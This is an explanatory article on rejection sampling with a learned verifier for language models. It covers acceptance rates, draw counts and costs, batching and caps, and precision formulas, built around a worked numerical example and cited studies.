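# Rejection sampling with a learned verifier: what extra compute buys in accuracy

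## What is rejection sampling with a learned verifier?

Rejection sampling with a learned verifier is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model without retraining it. A program repeatedly puts the same question to the model, called the generator. A second model, called the verifier, scores each answer as it arrives, and the program returns the first answer that scores high enough. The method requires extra computation at the time of use. A question that the generator could have answered in one call may take five or fifty, and each call also needs a run of the verifier.

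The method is a form of test-time scaling, also called inference scaling, which means using more computation on a trained model to improve its output. It is simple enough to analyze exactly, and *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives its accuracy and compute use on a single question. Most of the notation below follows that paper.

### The procedure

The user first fixes a threshold, which is the lowest verifier score at which the program will accept an answer. For each question the program then does the following:

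1. Draw an answer from the generator.
2. Score the answer with the verifier.
3. If the score is at or above the threshold, return the answer and stop.
4. Otherwise discard the answer and go back to step 1.

Rejection sampling can take many draws to find an answer the verifier accepts, so practical systems cap the number of draws. If the system reaches the cap without accepting an answer, it either abstains or returns some other answer. When Dorner and colleagues ran the method over whole test sets, they stopped at 25 draws and counted a question with no accepted answer as wrong. A related algorithm in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) instead draws once more from the generator and returns that answer unchecked.

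The generator produces each answer without access to the discarded ones, so the tenth is as likely to be correct as the first. This distinguishes the method from those in which a model criticises and revises its own work.

### Why the answers differ

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program converts these numbers into probabilities proportional to exp(z/t), where t is the temperature setting, and picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question may therefore diverge at the third word, and one may go on to set up the wrong equation.

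At temperature 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift weight towards the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely one, so redrawing produces the same answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) saw this effect in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, where they found by trial that temperature 0 worked best when the model had one guess at a problem, and 0.7 when it had a hundred.

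Training can also remove the variety that the method needs. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for up to 100 passes over the data. Its accuracy with a single guess rose more or less throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell, because the model became overconfident and its guesses grew more alike. They therefore stopped training their generator after two passes.

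For a given question, π is the probability that one draw is correct. It depends on the generator, the question and the sampling settings. Each draw counts as either correct or incorrect.

### What a verifier's score is

A verifier takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a number, without access to the true answer, though developers need true answers to train it. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions from the generator for each of about 7,500 training problems, labelled each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second language model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Their default verifier made this estimate after every token of the solution, and it ended up more accurate than one that judged only the finished text.

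Training labels depend on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still counts as correct. The verifier also makes mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, it gave a correct solution a low score, possibly because the problem mentioned both "4 times" and "4 potatoes".

A verifier does not need special training to verify answers. Dorner and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to reason about an answer and then grade its correctness from 0 to 10. They repeated this five times per answer, averaged the grades and rescaled the average to between 0 and 1. Averaging repeated grades gives a finer scale, which allows more choices of threshold.

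The procedure depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer squared every score between 0 and 1, and squared the threshold too, the program would accept the same answers. A threshold of 0.9 therefore doesn't guarantee that 90% of accepted answers are correct.

### Exact and imperfect checkers

Some checkers never accept a wrong answer. The standard example is a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formally written proof and accepts the proof only if it is valid. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call such a checker an oracle. A proof checker may still fail to confirm a valid proof, for instance by running out of time, but that error is fairly harmless because the system can keep sampling until the checker accepts a valid proof.

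Most tasks have no exact checker. Unit tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so code that fails on other inputs can still pass. Reward models, which learn to score outputs from labelled examples or human preferences, can give wrong answers high scores, and so can language models prompted to act as judges. These are imperfect verifiers, and drawing more answers does not help distinguish the wrong answers they accept from the correct ones. Of the twenty papers that Stroebl and colleagues surveyed, eight used an exact checker, in each case a proof checker for mathematics. The other twelve, on coding, question answering, planning and some mathematics, used imperfect verifiers.

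It can be hard to tell whether a verifier makes mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues used the unit tests in two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier. They could count its errors only because extended versions of both benchmarks exist with many more hidden tests. If a program passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, the verifier had accepted a wrong answer.

### The textbook method of the same name

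Long before language models, statisticians used rejection sampling for a different purpose, to draw random numbers from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (von Neumann, 1961), a summary first printed in 1951, gives an early description. To draw a number between 0 and 1 with density f, von Neumann chose a scaling factor a that kept a·f(x) at or below 1, drew two uniform random numbers X and Y, and kept X if Y ≤ a·f(X). The chance of keeping X is proportional to f(X), so the kept values have density f.

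The general version samples from a target distribution q using any convenient proposal distribution p. Let c be the largest value of the ratio q(x)/p(x). The program draws X from p, draws U uniformly between 0 and 1, and accepts X if U ≤ q(X)/(c·p(X)). The accepted values follow q exactly, and the program accepts one candidate in c on average. *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the example of sampling from a normal distribution using the heavier-tailed t distribution with two degrees of freedom. In that example c is 1.257, so the program accepts about 80% of candidates. The method requires that the user can evaluate q and p, at least up to a constant factor, and that q(x)/p(x) has a finite upper bound.

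For question answering, the ideal target q would be the generator's distribution p restricted to correct answers, but computing the ratio q/p would require already knowing which answers are correct. Rejection sampling with a verifier instead targets the generator's distribution restricted to answers the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts a single draw with probability s, this target multiplies the generator's probability of each accepted answer by 1/s and gives every other answer probability 0. The ratio q/p is therefore either 1/s or 0, and its largest value c is 1/s, so the textbook rule accepts with probability 1 or 0. The sampler therefore doesn't need the random number U or the generator's probabilities.

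Von Neumann also had a case of this kind, in which he picked a random direction by drawing points in a unit square and discarding those outside the circle of radius 1. About 79% of the points remained, spread evenly over the quarter-disc. For a language model, the square corresponds to everything the generator might write, and the quarter-disc corresponds to the answers that score above the threshold. The procedure samples exactly from that region, but the share of correct answers in it depends on the verifier.

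Both probabilities are available in some uses of language models. In speculative decoding, described in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), a small, fast model proposes tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them according to the ratio of the two models' probabilities. After a rejection, the program draws from a corrected distribution, so the output has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own. This speeds up generation without changing accuracy. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) applies the textbook rule to a target defined by a reward model, with a parameter β that sets how far to trust the reward. The rule accepts every draw when β is very large, and a small β suits a reward model that is accurate and robust.

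The term "rejection sampling" has other meanings in the literature. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers use it for best-of-N, which draws a fixed number N of answers and returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses it for a training method that generates completions, keeps those that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the generator on them.

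### From ranking mathematics to filtering stories

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained verifiers for GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that they released with the paper and that current models largely solve. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score, without setting a threshold. This is best-of-N with N = 100. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. They equated this gain with a thirtyfold increase in model size. With small training sets, the verifier gave no benefit. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse clues.

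Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a threshold and redraws in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a study of how to prevent rare but serious failures. They fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter model on fan fiction, then gave it three sentences of a story and asked for one more in which no character was injured. A 304-million-parameter classifier estimated how likely each completion was to contain an injury, and the system redrew until one scored below about 0.002, for up to 100 attempts.

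At that setting the classifier rejected about a quarter of randomly chosen completions, but 50–60% of those proposed during rejection sampling. The second figure is higher because prompts whose completions mostly fail cause many redraws and so count more heavily in it. The strictness did little harm to the writing, since human raters preferred filtered completions to unfiltered ones 49–50% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

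Few have followed this example to raise accuracy. Dorner and colleagues attribute this to two practical drawbacks: the user controls the number of draws only indirectly, through the threshold, and the draws are hard to run in parallel, since each is made only if the last was rejected.

### True positives, false positives and the ROC curve

Two rates describe a verifier at a given threshold. The true positive rate, T, is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The false positive rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose that a generator answers one question 10,000 times, with π = 0.3, and that the verifier sorts the answers as follows:

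| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,800 | 350 | 2,150 |
| Rejected | 1,200 | 6,650 | 7,850 |
| All | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Then T = 1,800/3,000 = 0.60 and F = 350/7,000 = 0.05. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is higher than F, at 350/2,150, or about 16%. Unlike F, this share changes with π even when the verifier stays the same.

An exact checker has F = 0, and the story filter comes close. Ziegler and colleagues tested their final classifier on 100,033 completions, of which 2,447 contained an injury. (They called an injury a "positive", the reverse of the labels used here.) The classifier accepted 2 of the 2,447 and rejected 24.5% of the harmless completions, so F is about 0.0008 and T is about 0.75.

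Both rates are measured on the answers that a particular generator tends to produce. Contractors who rewrote passages to mislead the same classifier, using a tool that suggested substitute words, took 26 minutes on average to find an injury that it scored as safe. The low F applied to ordinary completions, not to text written to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The rates can also vary between questions, and Ziegler's figures pool many prompts. Dorner and colleagues obtained T and F for single questions by drawing 1,000 answers to each one, scoring them and comparing the scores with the known solution.

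Raising the threshold never adds accepted answers, so neither T nor F can rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots T against F as the threshold moves. It runs from (1, 1), where the verifier accepts everything, to (0, 0), where it accepts nothing. A verifier that scored answers at random would trace the diagonal between these corners, and a useful verifier's curve lies above it. A test suite that reports only pass or fail has a single point between the corners.

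### The running example

The sections on cost, accuracy, scaling and best-of-N all use one invented example. A generator answers a question correctly with probability π = 0.3, and its verifier has four thresholds. The counts are for 10,000 draws, of which 3,000 are correct and 7,000 wrong.

| Threshold | F | T | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2,700 | 1,400 |
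| Moderate | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1,800 | 350 |
| Strict | 0.01 | 0.20 | 600 | 70 |
| Very strict | 0.001 | 0.02 | 60 | 7 |

Straight lines join the four points to each other and to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). A program can reach any point on these lines by choosing between two neighbouring thresholds at random for each draw. For example, if it chooses the lenient and moderate thresholds with equal probability, F is 0.125 and T is 0.75, each halfway between its values at the two thresholds.

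From right to left, the segments have slopes of 0.125, 2, 10, 20 and 20. Moving from accepting everything to the lenient threshold removes 80% of the wrong answers but only 10% of the correct ones. The last two slopes are equal because the strict and very strict points lie on the same line through the origin, T = 20F. Everywhere on that line, the verifier is 20 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. The curve reaches F = 0 only where T is also 0, so any setting that returns answers will sometimes return a wrong one.

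## How much compute does an accepted answer cost?

The compute needed to get an accepted answer depends mainly on the acceptance rate s, the probability that the program accepts any one draw. A draw is correct and accepted with probability πT, and wrong but accepted with probability (1−π)F, so s = πT + (1−π)F. At the moderate threshold of the running example, s = 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215, which matches the 2,150 accepted answers out of 10,000. An operator can estimate s by counting acceptances, but needs true answers to estimate accuracy.

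### The number of draws

The program stops at draw n if the verifier rejects the first n−1 answers and accepts the next one. Since the draws are independent, the probability of this is

P(n) = (1−s)^(n−1) · s.

If the verifier accepts each draw independently with probability s, the number of draws up to the first acceptance follows a geometric distribution, like the number of coin tosses needed to get the first head. The program makes more than n draws only if the verifier rejects the first n, which happens with probability (1−s)^n.

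The program always makes a first draw, and with probability 1−s it rejects the answer and starts over. The mean number of draws, C, therefore satisfies C = 1 + (1−s)C, which gives C = 1/s. By the same argument, the mean of the squared number of draws, M, satisfies M = 1 + (1−s)(2C + M), so M = (2−s)/s². The variance is M − C² = (1−s)/s².

For the four thresholds of the running example, the formulas give:

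| Threshold | Acceptance rate s | Mean draws C | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.41 | 2.44 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Moderate | 0.215 | 4.65 | 3 | 13 | 20 |
| Strict | 0.067 | 14.9 | 10 | 44 | 67 |
| Very strict | 0.0067 | 149 | 104 | 446 | 686 |

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested the formula for the mean on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps. A program checked each segment exactly and made the model restart any segment that contained an error, so the acceptance rate was the probability of getting a whole segment right. They predicted 1.22 attempts per four-step segment and 2.23 per sixteen-step segment, based on a previously measured error rate of 4.9% per step. The measured averages were 1.21 and 2.08.

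### How uneven the cost is

The number of draws in a single run can be far from the mean. At the moderate threshold, the program accepts the first draw in 21.5% of runs and needs at most 3 draws in about half. But 8.9% of runs need more than 10 draws, and these account for 28% of all draws. The standard deviation is 4.1 draws, almost as large as the mean of 4.65.

Earlier rejections do not reduce the expected number of draws still needed. After 10 rejected draws at the moderate threshold, a run still needs another 4.65 on average, the same as at the start. This assumes that s is known. When questions differ in difficulty, a long series of rejections also suggests that the question is hard.

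The total number of draws over many runs is much easier to predict than the number for a single run. A thousand independent runs with s = 0.215 need 4,651 draws on average, with a standard deviation of 130, or about 3%. An operator can therefore estimate the compute for a large workload fairly accurately, even though some users will wait several times longer than others.

### Why a perfect verifier still needs several draws

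A perfect verifier accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones, so T = 1, F = 0 and s = π. The mean number of draws is then 1/π, or 3.33 in the running example. The verifier can't accept a correct answer until the generator produces one, so if the generator is right once in a thousand attempts, it takes a thousand draws on average.

The lenient threshold needs only 2.44 draws per accepted answer, fewer than a perfect verifier needs, because it accepts 20% of wrong answers and each of these ends the search early. Needing few draws is therefore not a sign of a good verifier.

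Rejecting correct answers increases the mean number of draws. The moderate threshold rejects 40% of them. If it accepted them all and still accepted 5% of wrong answers, s would be 0.335 and the mean would fall from 4.65 draws to 2.99. At the very strict threshold, the mean is 149 draws, almost entirely because the program rejects correct answers. An average run produces about 45 correct answers, and the program discards about 44 of them. If it accepted every correct answer and F stayed the same, the mean would be 3.33 draws.

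A better generator also reduces the number of draws, but each draw may take more compute. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, estimated the compute for an answer as the model's parameter count times its average output length. By this measure, one answer from Llama-3-70B to a problem from the MATH benchmark takes as much compute as 7.8 answers from Llama-3-8B. With a perfect verifier that takes no compute to run, a small model with π = 0.3 needs 3.33 draws on average, so the large model would use more compute even if it were always right. If the small model had π = 0.1, it would need 10 draws on average, and the large model would use less compute if its own π were above 0.78.

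### The cost of generation and verification

Each draw requires one generation, at cost c_g, and one verification, at cost c_v. The expected cost of an accepted answer is therefore

(c_g + c_v)/s.

Zhao and colleagues derive the same expression with the cost of one generation set to 1.

Suppose generating one answer without checking it costs 1 cent. At the moderate threshold, the expected cost of an accepted answer is 2/0.215 = 9.3 cents if the verifier costs as much as the generator, and 1.1/0.215 = 5.1 cents if it costs a tenth as much.

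The higher-compute verifier accepts 21.5% of draws. The lower-compute verifier uses less compute per accepted answer as long as it accepts more than 11.8%. This comparison does not account for any difference in the accuracy of the accepted answers.

Some verifiers use a small fraction of the generator's compute, while others use more than the generator does. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The first, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads an answer and outputs a score, used 2% as much compute as the generator and 0.1% as much time. The second, Heimdall, is a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A single Heimdall check used over 50% more compute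 than generating the answer.

The gap in time is so large because the scoring model processes the whole answer in one pass, while a reasoning verifier generates text one token at a time. Montgomery and colleagues also shortened the scoring model's input by removing the generator's reasoning and keeping only the final solution. A check can use many tokens even when the verdict is short. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a yes-or-no judgement on an arithmetic step, the check used 0.874 times as many tokens as solving the step.

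When verification takes a lot of compute, a program can first filter the answers with a score that takes little. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) analyzes a system that generates and scores every answer but sends only those above a score threshold to an exact verifier. Let c_1 be the compute used to generate and score an answer, c_2 the compute used for the exact check, q the share of answers that reach the check, and s the share that pass both stages. The expected compute per accepted answer is (c_1 + c_2·q)/s.

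Suppose that scoring an answer with the verifier in the running example takes a tenth of the compute of a generation, and that an exact check takes as much compute as ten generations. Checking every answer exactly, without scoring it first, would take the compute of 11/0.3 = 36.7 generations per accepted answer on average. With the moderate threshold as a filter, 21.5% of all answers reach the exact check and 18% of all answers pass it, so the average is (1.1 + 2.15)/0.18 = 18.1 generations.

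The filter is less useful when the exact check takes little compute. If a check takes as much compute as one generation, checking everything takes the equivalent of 6.7 generations per accepted answer. Filtering at the moderate threshold takes 7.3, because the filter discards 40% of the correct answers. The lenient threshold still helps, at 5.6, because it discards only 10% of them.

### Wrong answers may be longer

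Providers usually charge by the token, so long answers cost more than short ones. If the cost varies between draws, c_g and c_v in the formula become averages over all draws, including the rejected ones. This follows from Wald's identity, under which the expected total cost equals the expected number of draws times the average cost of one draw, provided that draws are independent and the decision to stop does not depend on future draws.

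Several studies find that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examined stored answers to mathematics and coding problems that small open models mostly failed. Correct answers averaged about 300–450 characters and wrong ones about 440–650. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports longer reasoning for wrong answers on three sets of mathematics problems. *Medmarks* (2026) reports the same tendency on medical questions, for reasoning models of various sizes and from various providers. One of its models, Mirothinker 1.5 30B, reached the 32,000-token limit in 13% of evaluations.

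These comparisons combine answers to different questions, so they don't measure how much longer wrong answers are than correct ones across repeated draws on the same question. Hard questions may produce both longer answers and more errors, and *Correct, Concise and Complete* finds that responses lengthen as problems get harder. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, finds much longer responses to questions that a model failed on every attempt than to questions it solved on every attempt, but this comparison has the same limitation.

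If wrong answers are longer than correct ones, an estimate that uses only the returned answers will be too low. Suppose that wrong answers in the running example are 1.5 times as long as correct ones. The average draw is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35 times the length of a correct answer. An accepted answer at the moderate threshold takes 4.65 draws, so the generated text totals 6.28 times the length of a correct answer. The returned answers are mostly correct, so they average only 1.08 times the length of a correct answer. Multiplying this by 4.65 draws gives 5.03, which underestimates the generated text by 20%.

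### Waiting time and parallel draws

If the program draws one answer at a time, the user waits for each generation and check in turn. Drawing m answers at once shortens the wait. The program checks the whole batch and returns one of the accepted answers at random. If there are none, it draws another batch. When each draw is accepted with probability s, a batch contains at least one accepted answer with probability 1−(1−s)^m, so the expected number of batches is 1/(1−(1−s)^m) and the expected number of draws is m/(1−(1−s)^m).

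The time saved depends on how long a batch takes. Montgomery and colleagues timed their 32-billion-parameter generator on a single graphics processor (GPU). One answer took 273 seconds on average, four in parallel took 288, and eight took 448. Generating a few answers in parallel adds little time because the GPU reads the model's weights from memory for every token, and one reading can serve several answers. The table combines their timings with the moderate threshold's acceptance rate and leaves out verification, which took under a second for a batch of 16 with their scoring model.

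| Draws per batch | Mean batches | Mean draws | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 21.2 minutes |
| 2 | 2.61 | 5.21 | 12.0 minutes |
| 4 | 1.61 | 6.45 | 7.7 minutes |
| 8 | 1.17 | 9.35 | 8.7 minutes |
| 16 | 1.02 | 16.3 | 13.3 minutes |

Batches of four reduce the average wait by nearly two thirds but increase the number of draws by 39%. They shorten the slowest runs even more, reducing the 99th percentile from 20 successive draws (about 91 minutes) to 5 batches (about 24 minutes). Larger batches are slower on this hardware because the GPU no longer has spare capacity. With more GPUs, the wait would keep falling towards the time for a single draw, but wasted draws would keep increasing.

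An operator who pays by the token pays for all 6.45 draws, including the wasted ones. An operator who rents the GPU by the hour and would otherwise leave it partly idle saves money with batches of four, because each accepted answer occupies the GPU for less time.

The program could also stop the remaining generations as soon as it accepts one answer. This saves some tokens but favours answers that finish early, so the returned answers would be distributed differently from those sampled one at a time.

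### Capping the number of draws

A cap of N draws limits the cost of the worst case. The program reaches the cap without an accepted answer with probability (1−s)^N. The expected number of draws, which Zhao and colleagues also derive, falls to

(1−(1−s)^N)/s.

At the moderate threshold with a cap of N = 10, a run takes 4.24 draws on average and ends without an accepted answer 8.9% of the time. The cap saves few draws because the runs it cuts off have already used 10 each. The table also includes a cap of 25, which Dorner and colleagues used on whole test sets.

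| Threshold | Mean draws, N = 10 | No answer, N = 10 | Mean draws, N = 25 | No answer, N = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2.43 | 0.5% | 2.44 | under 0.1% |
| Moderate | 4.24 | 8.9% | 4.64 | 0.2% |
| Strict | 7.47 | 50.0% | 12.3 | 17.7% |
| Very strict | 9.70 | 93.5% | 23.1 | 84.5% |

A cap on draws per attempt does not change the average number of draws per accepted answer. At the moderate threshold with N = 10, the program makes an average of 4.24 draws per attempt and accepts an answer in 91.1% of attempts, which gives 4.24/0.911 = 4.65 draws per accepted answer, the same as without a cap. The cap reduces the number of draws only by ending some attempts without an accepted answer. To keep the share of such attempts at or below ε, the cap must be at least ln ε / ln(1−s). For ε = 1%, this means 20 draws at the moderate threshold and 686 at the very strict one.

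If the system must always return an answer, the fallback may require extra compute. The capped procedure that Zhao and colleagues analyze returns the last rejected answer, so it needs no further draws. A final unchecked draw, as in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, adds only 0.09 generations on average at the moderate threshold with N = 10. The extra draw is also the better choice in the running example, where a fresh draw is correct 30% of the time and a rejected answer only 15%.

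Compared with always making N draws, stopping at the first acceptance saves a lot when s is high and little when it is low. In the running example, the moderate threshold uses 4.24 of a possible 10 draws, a saving of 58%. Iyengar found savings of only 5–25% in simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with each problem's public tests as the verifier. The generators never solved most of the problems, and the tests rarely accepted a wrong program, so on many problems the system made every allowed draw without accepting a program.

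## How accurate is an accepted answer, and where does the gain come from?

On a single question, the accuracy of rejection sampling is its precision, A, the probability that an accepted answer is correct. At the moderate threshold in the running example, the verifier accepts 2,150 of 10,000 draws. Of the accepted draws, 1,800 are correct, so A = 1,800/2,150 = 0.837, compared with 0.30 for the generator alone.

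### The precision formula

In terms of probabilities, this calculation is Bayes' rule, which divides the probability that a draw is both correct and accepted by the acceptance rate s:

A = πT/s = πT/(πT + (1−π)F).

If a question's π is known, the accuracy of an accepted answer does not depend on how many draws it took. A run ends at draw n with a correct answer with probability (1−s)^(n−1)·πT, and with any answer with probability (1−s)^(n−1)·s, so an answer accepted at draw n is correct with probability πT/s for every n. At the strict threshold, about 3% of runs reach a fiftieth draw, and an answer accepted there is correct 89.6% of the time, the same as one accepted on the first draw. If π is unknown, an answer accepted late deserves less trust.

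Dorner and colleagues tested the formula on individual questions from GSM8K. For one question that they examine closely, with answers generated by the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, the predictions were within one percentage point of the simulated accuracy. They used the same 1,000 answers to measure T and F and to simulate the method, so the agreement mainly confirms the algebra and is weaker evidence that rates measured on one set of answers will hold for the next.

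### The odds form

The odds of being right are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Dividing A by 1−A cancels s and leaves

A/(1−A) = π/(1−π) × T/F.

An answer's odds of being correct change by a factor of T/F when the verifier accepts it. In medicine, this ratio is called the positive likelihood ratio of a diagnostic test. The generator in the running example starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43.

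| Threshold | T/F | Odds after acceptance | Precision A | Mean draws C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4.5 | 1.93 | 0.659 | 2.44 |
| Moderate | 12 | 5.14 | 0.837 | 4.65 |
| Strict | 20 | 8.57 | 0.896 | 14.9 |
| Very strict | 20 | 8.57 | 0.896 | 149 |

For a given π, precision depends only on the ratio of T to F. A verifier that accepted 6% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones would have the same precision as the moderate threshold but need ten times as many draws.

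The difference T−F, known as Youden's index, is another common summary of a classifier. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, use it to work out how far rejection sampling falls short of the best achievable accuracy. If nothing restricts how far the system may depart from the generator's usual answers, the best achievable accuracy is 1, and their result rearranges to

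A − π = C·π(1−π)(T−F).

The gain is zero when T = F and negative when T is below F. A larger T−F does not always mean a larger gain, because C also changes with the threshold. The lenient threshold has the largest T−F of the four, at 0.70, but the lowest precision. The very strict threshold has a T−F of only 0.019, but its mean of 149 draws compensates for the small difference.

### How accuracy is tied to cost

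Since C = 1/s, the precision formula can also be written as

A = C·π·T.

Dorner and colleagues use this form to plot accuracy against compute. It can be derived by counting the correct answers a run accepts. A run makes C draws on average, so it generates C·π correct answers on average, and the verifier accepts a share T of them. Because a run stops at its first acceptance, it accepts at most one correct answer, so the average number accepted equals the probability that the returned answer is correct. At the moderate threshold, this probability is 4.65 × 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.837.

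T cannot exceed 1, so reaching a precision of A takes at least A/π draws on average, however good the verifier is. For a precision of 0.837 at π = 0.3, the minimum is 2.79 draws. At the moderate threshold, where T = 0.6, it takes 2.79/0.6 = 4.65 draws. On a question with π = 0.05, the same precision would take at least 16.7 draws.

If T stays fixed, accuracy and the mean number of draws rise in the same proportion. Suppose the moderate verifier is improved so that it accepts 2% of wrong answers instead of 5%, and still accepts 60% of correct ones. Precision rises from 0.837 to 0.928, and the mean number of draws rises from 4.65 to 5.15, both by 11%. The extra draws occur because the verifier now rejects some wrong answers that would previously have ended the run.

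### Information from the verifier, selectivity from the draws

By the formula A = CπT, more draws improve accuracy only if C rises by a larger factor than T falls. Going from the strict to the very strict threshold multiplies C by ten and divides T by ten, so the program makes ten times as many draws and the answers are no better. Keeping the strict threshold and throwing away nine out of ten accepted answers at random would have the same effect. Dorner and colleagues used this kind of random rejection to simulate long runs with verifiers whose highest threshold still accepted answers quickly.

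Extra draws don't improve accuracy if the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate. If it accepts 5% of each, the program needs 20 draws on average per accepted answer, and the accuracy is still 30%. If it accepts 5% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the odds of being right halve and the accuracy falls to about 18%.

The gain therefore comes from the information in the verifier's scores, since about 30% of the drawn answers are correct whether the program draws ten or ten thousand. Drawing more answers lets the program be selective and still return one. With only one draw, the program would return no answer 78.5% of the time at the moderate threshold.

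Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove a related result for any method of choosing among sampled answers. They consider a task with M possible answers, only one of them wrong, and a generator that picks among them uniformly at random. The generator's distribution is the same whichever answer is wrong, so its draws don't show which one to avoid. A selector with no other information therefore cannot reliably favour correct answers, even with unlimited draws, almost all of them correct.

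They also tested the effect of giving the selector more information while keeping the candidate answers the same. Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, had written several candidate patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real code repositories. A second model compared the patches in pairs and chose one. When it could also read the repository, it preferred the correct patch in 59% of pairs with one correct and one incorrect patch, up from 54% (ties count as half). The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. Choosing a correct patch whenever one was available would have solved 79.2%. This selector compares answers with each other instead of applying a threshold. Because the patches were the same, the improvement can only have come from better information.

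### The same verifier on easy and hard questions

If T and F are the same across questions, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the same factor, T/F, on each question, but the effect on accuracy depends on π. The table shows this effect for three questions at the moderate threshold, where T/F = 12.

| π | Odds before | Odds after | Precision A | Gain (points) | Mean draws C |
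|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.63 | 0.387 | 34 | 12.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 5.14 | 0.837 | 54 | 4.65 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 108 | 0.991 | 9 | 1.83 |

On the hard question, the program makes almost 13 draws, and the accepted answer is still more likely to be wrong than right. Wrong answers are so common there that the 5% of them that pass the verifier outnumber the correct answers that pass. The same problem occurs in screening for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false even if the test is good.

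On the easy question, the gain in percentage points is small, but the error rate falls from 10% to 0.9%, a factor of about 11. On the hard question, it falls only from 95% to 61%. Which improvement is more useful depends on the application. A verifier with ratio r = T/F gives its largest gain in percentage points at π = 1/(1+√r). For r = 12, this is π = 0.22, where accuracy rises to 0.78.

The odds form also shows how good the verifier must be to reach a target precision. For 90% precision, the odds that an accepted answer is correct must be 9, so T/F must be 9(1−π)/π. This is 21 at π = 0.3 and 171 at π = 0.05. The running example's verifier has a T/F slightly below 21 at its best threshold.

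A weak generator may therefore be unable to match a stronger one. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if a strong model's accuracy with one answer exceeds a weak model's accuracy among answers that pass the verifier, the weak model cannot match it, however many answers it draws. On the hard question above, a model that is right 40% of the time with a single unchecked answer outperforms the weaker model with its verifier. A stricter threshold may raise the weak model's accuracy among accepted answers, but more draws at the same threshold will not.

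### Success under a cap

With a cap of N draws, the program returns a correct answer at draw n with probability (1−s)^(n−1)·πT, for n up to N. Adding these probabilities gives the chance of success:

πT·(1 + (1−s) + … + (1−s)^(N−1)) = A·(1−(1−s)^N).

The chance of success is the precision multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that makes all N draws and picks at random among the accepted answers. The proof gives each answer a random arrival time, so that picking an accepted answer at random is equivalent to taking the first to arrive. Drawing more answers after the first acceptance therefore does not raise the chance of success, unless the system uses them in another way, such as by comparing their scores.

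At the moderate threshold with N = 10, the verifier accepts an answer in 91.1% of runs, and accepted answers are correct with probability 0.837. If the system abstains in the other 8.9% of runs, success is 0.837 × 0.911 = 0.763. Success rises to 0.776 if the system returns the last rejected answer in those runs, or to 0.789 if it returns one more unchecked draw.

The table shows the success rate of a system that abstains. The last column gives the smallest cap at which this rate exceeds 0.3, the probability that a single unchecked answer is correct.

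| Threshold | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 25 | No cap | Smallest useful cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.270 | 0.655 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 2 |
| Moderate | 0.180 | 0.763 | 0.835 | 0.837 | 2 |
| Strict | 0.060 | 0.448 | 0.737 | 0.896 | 6 |
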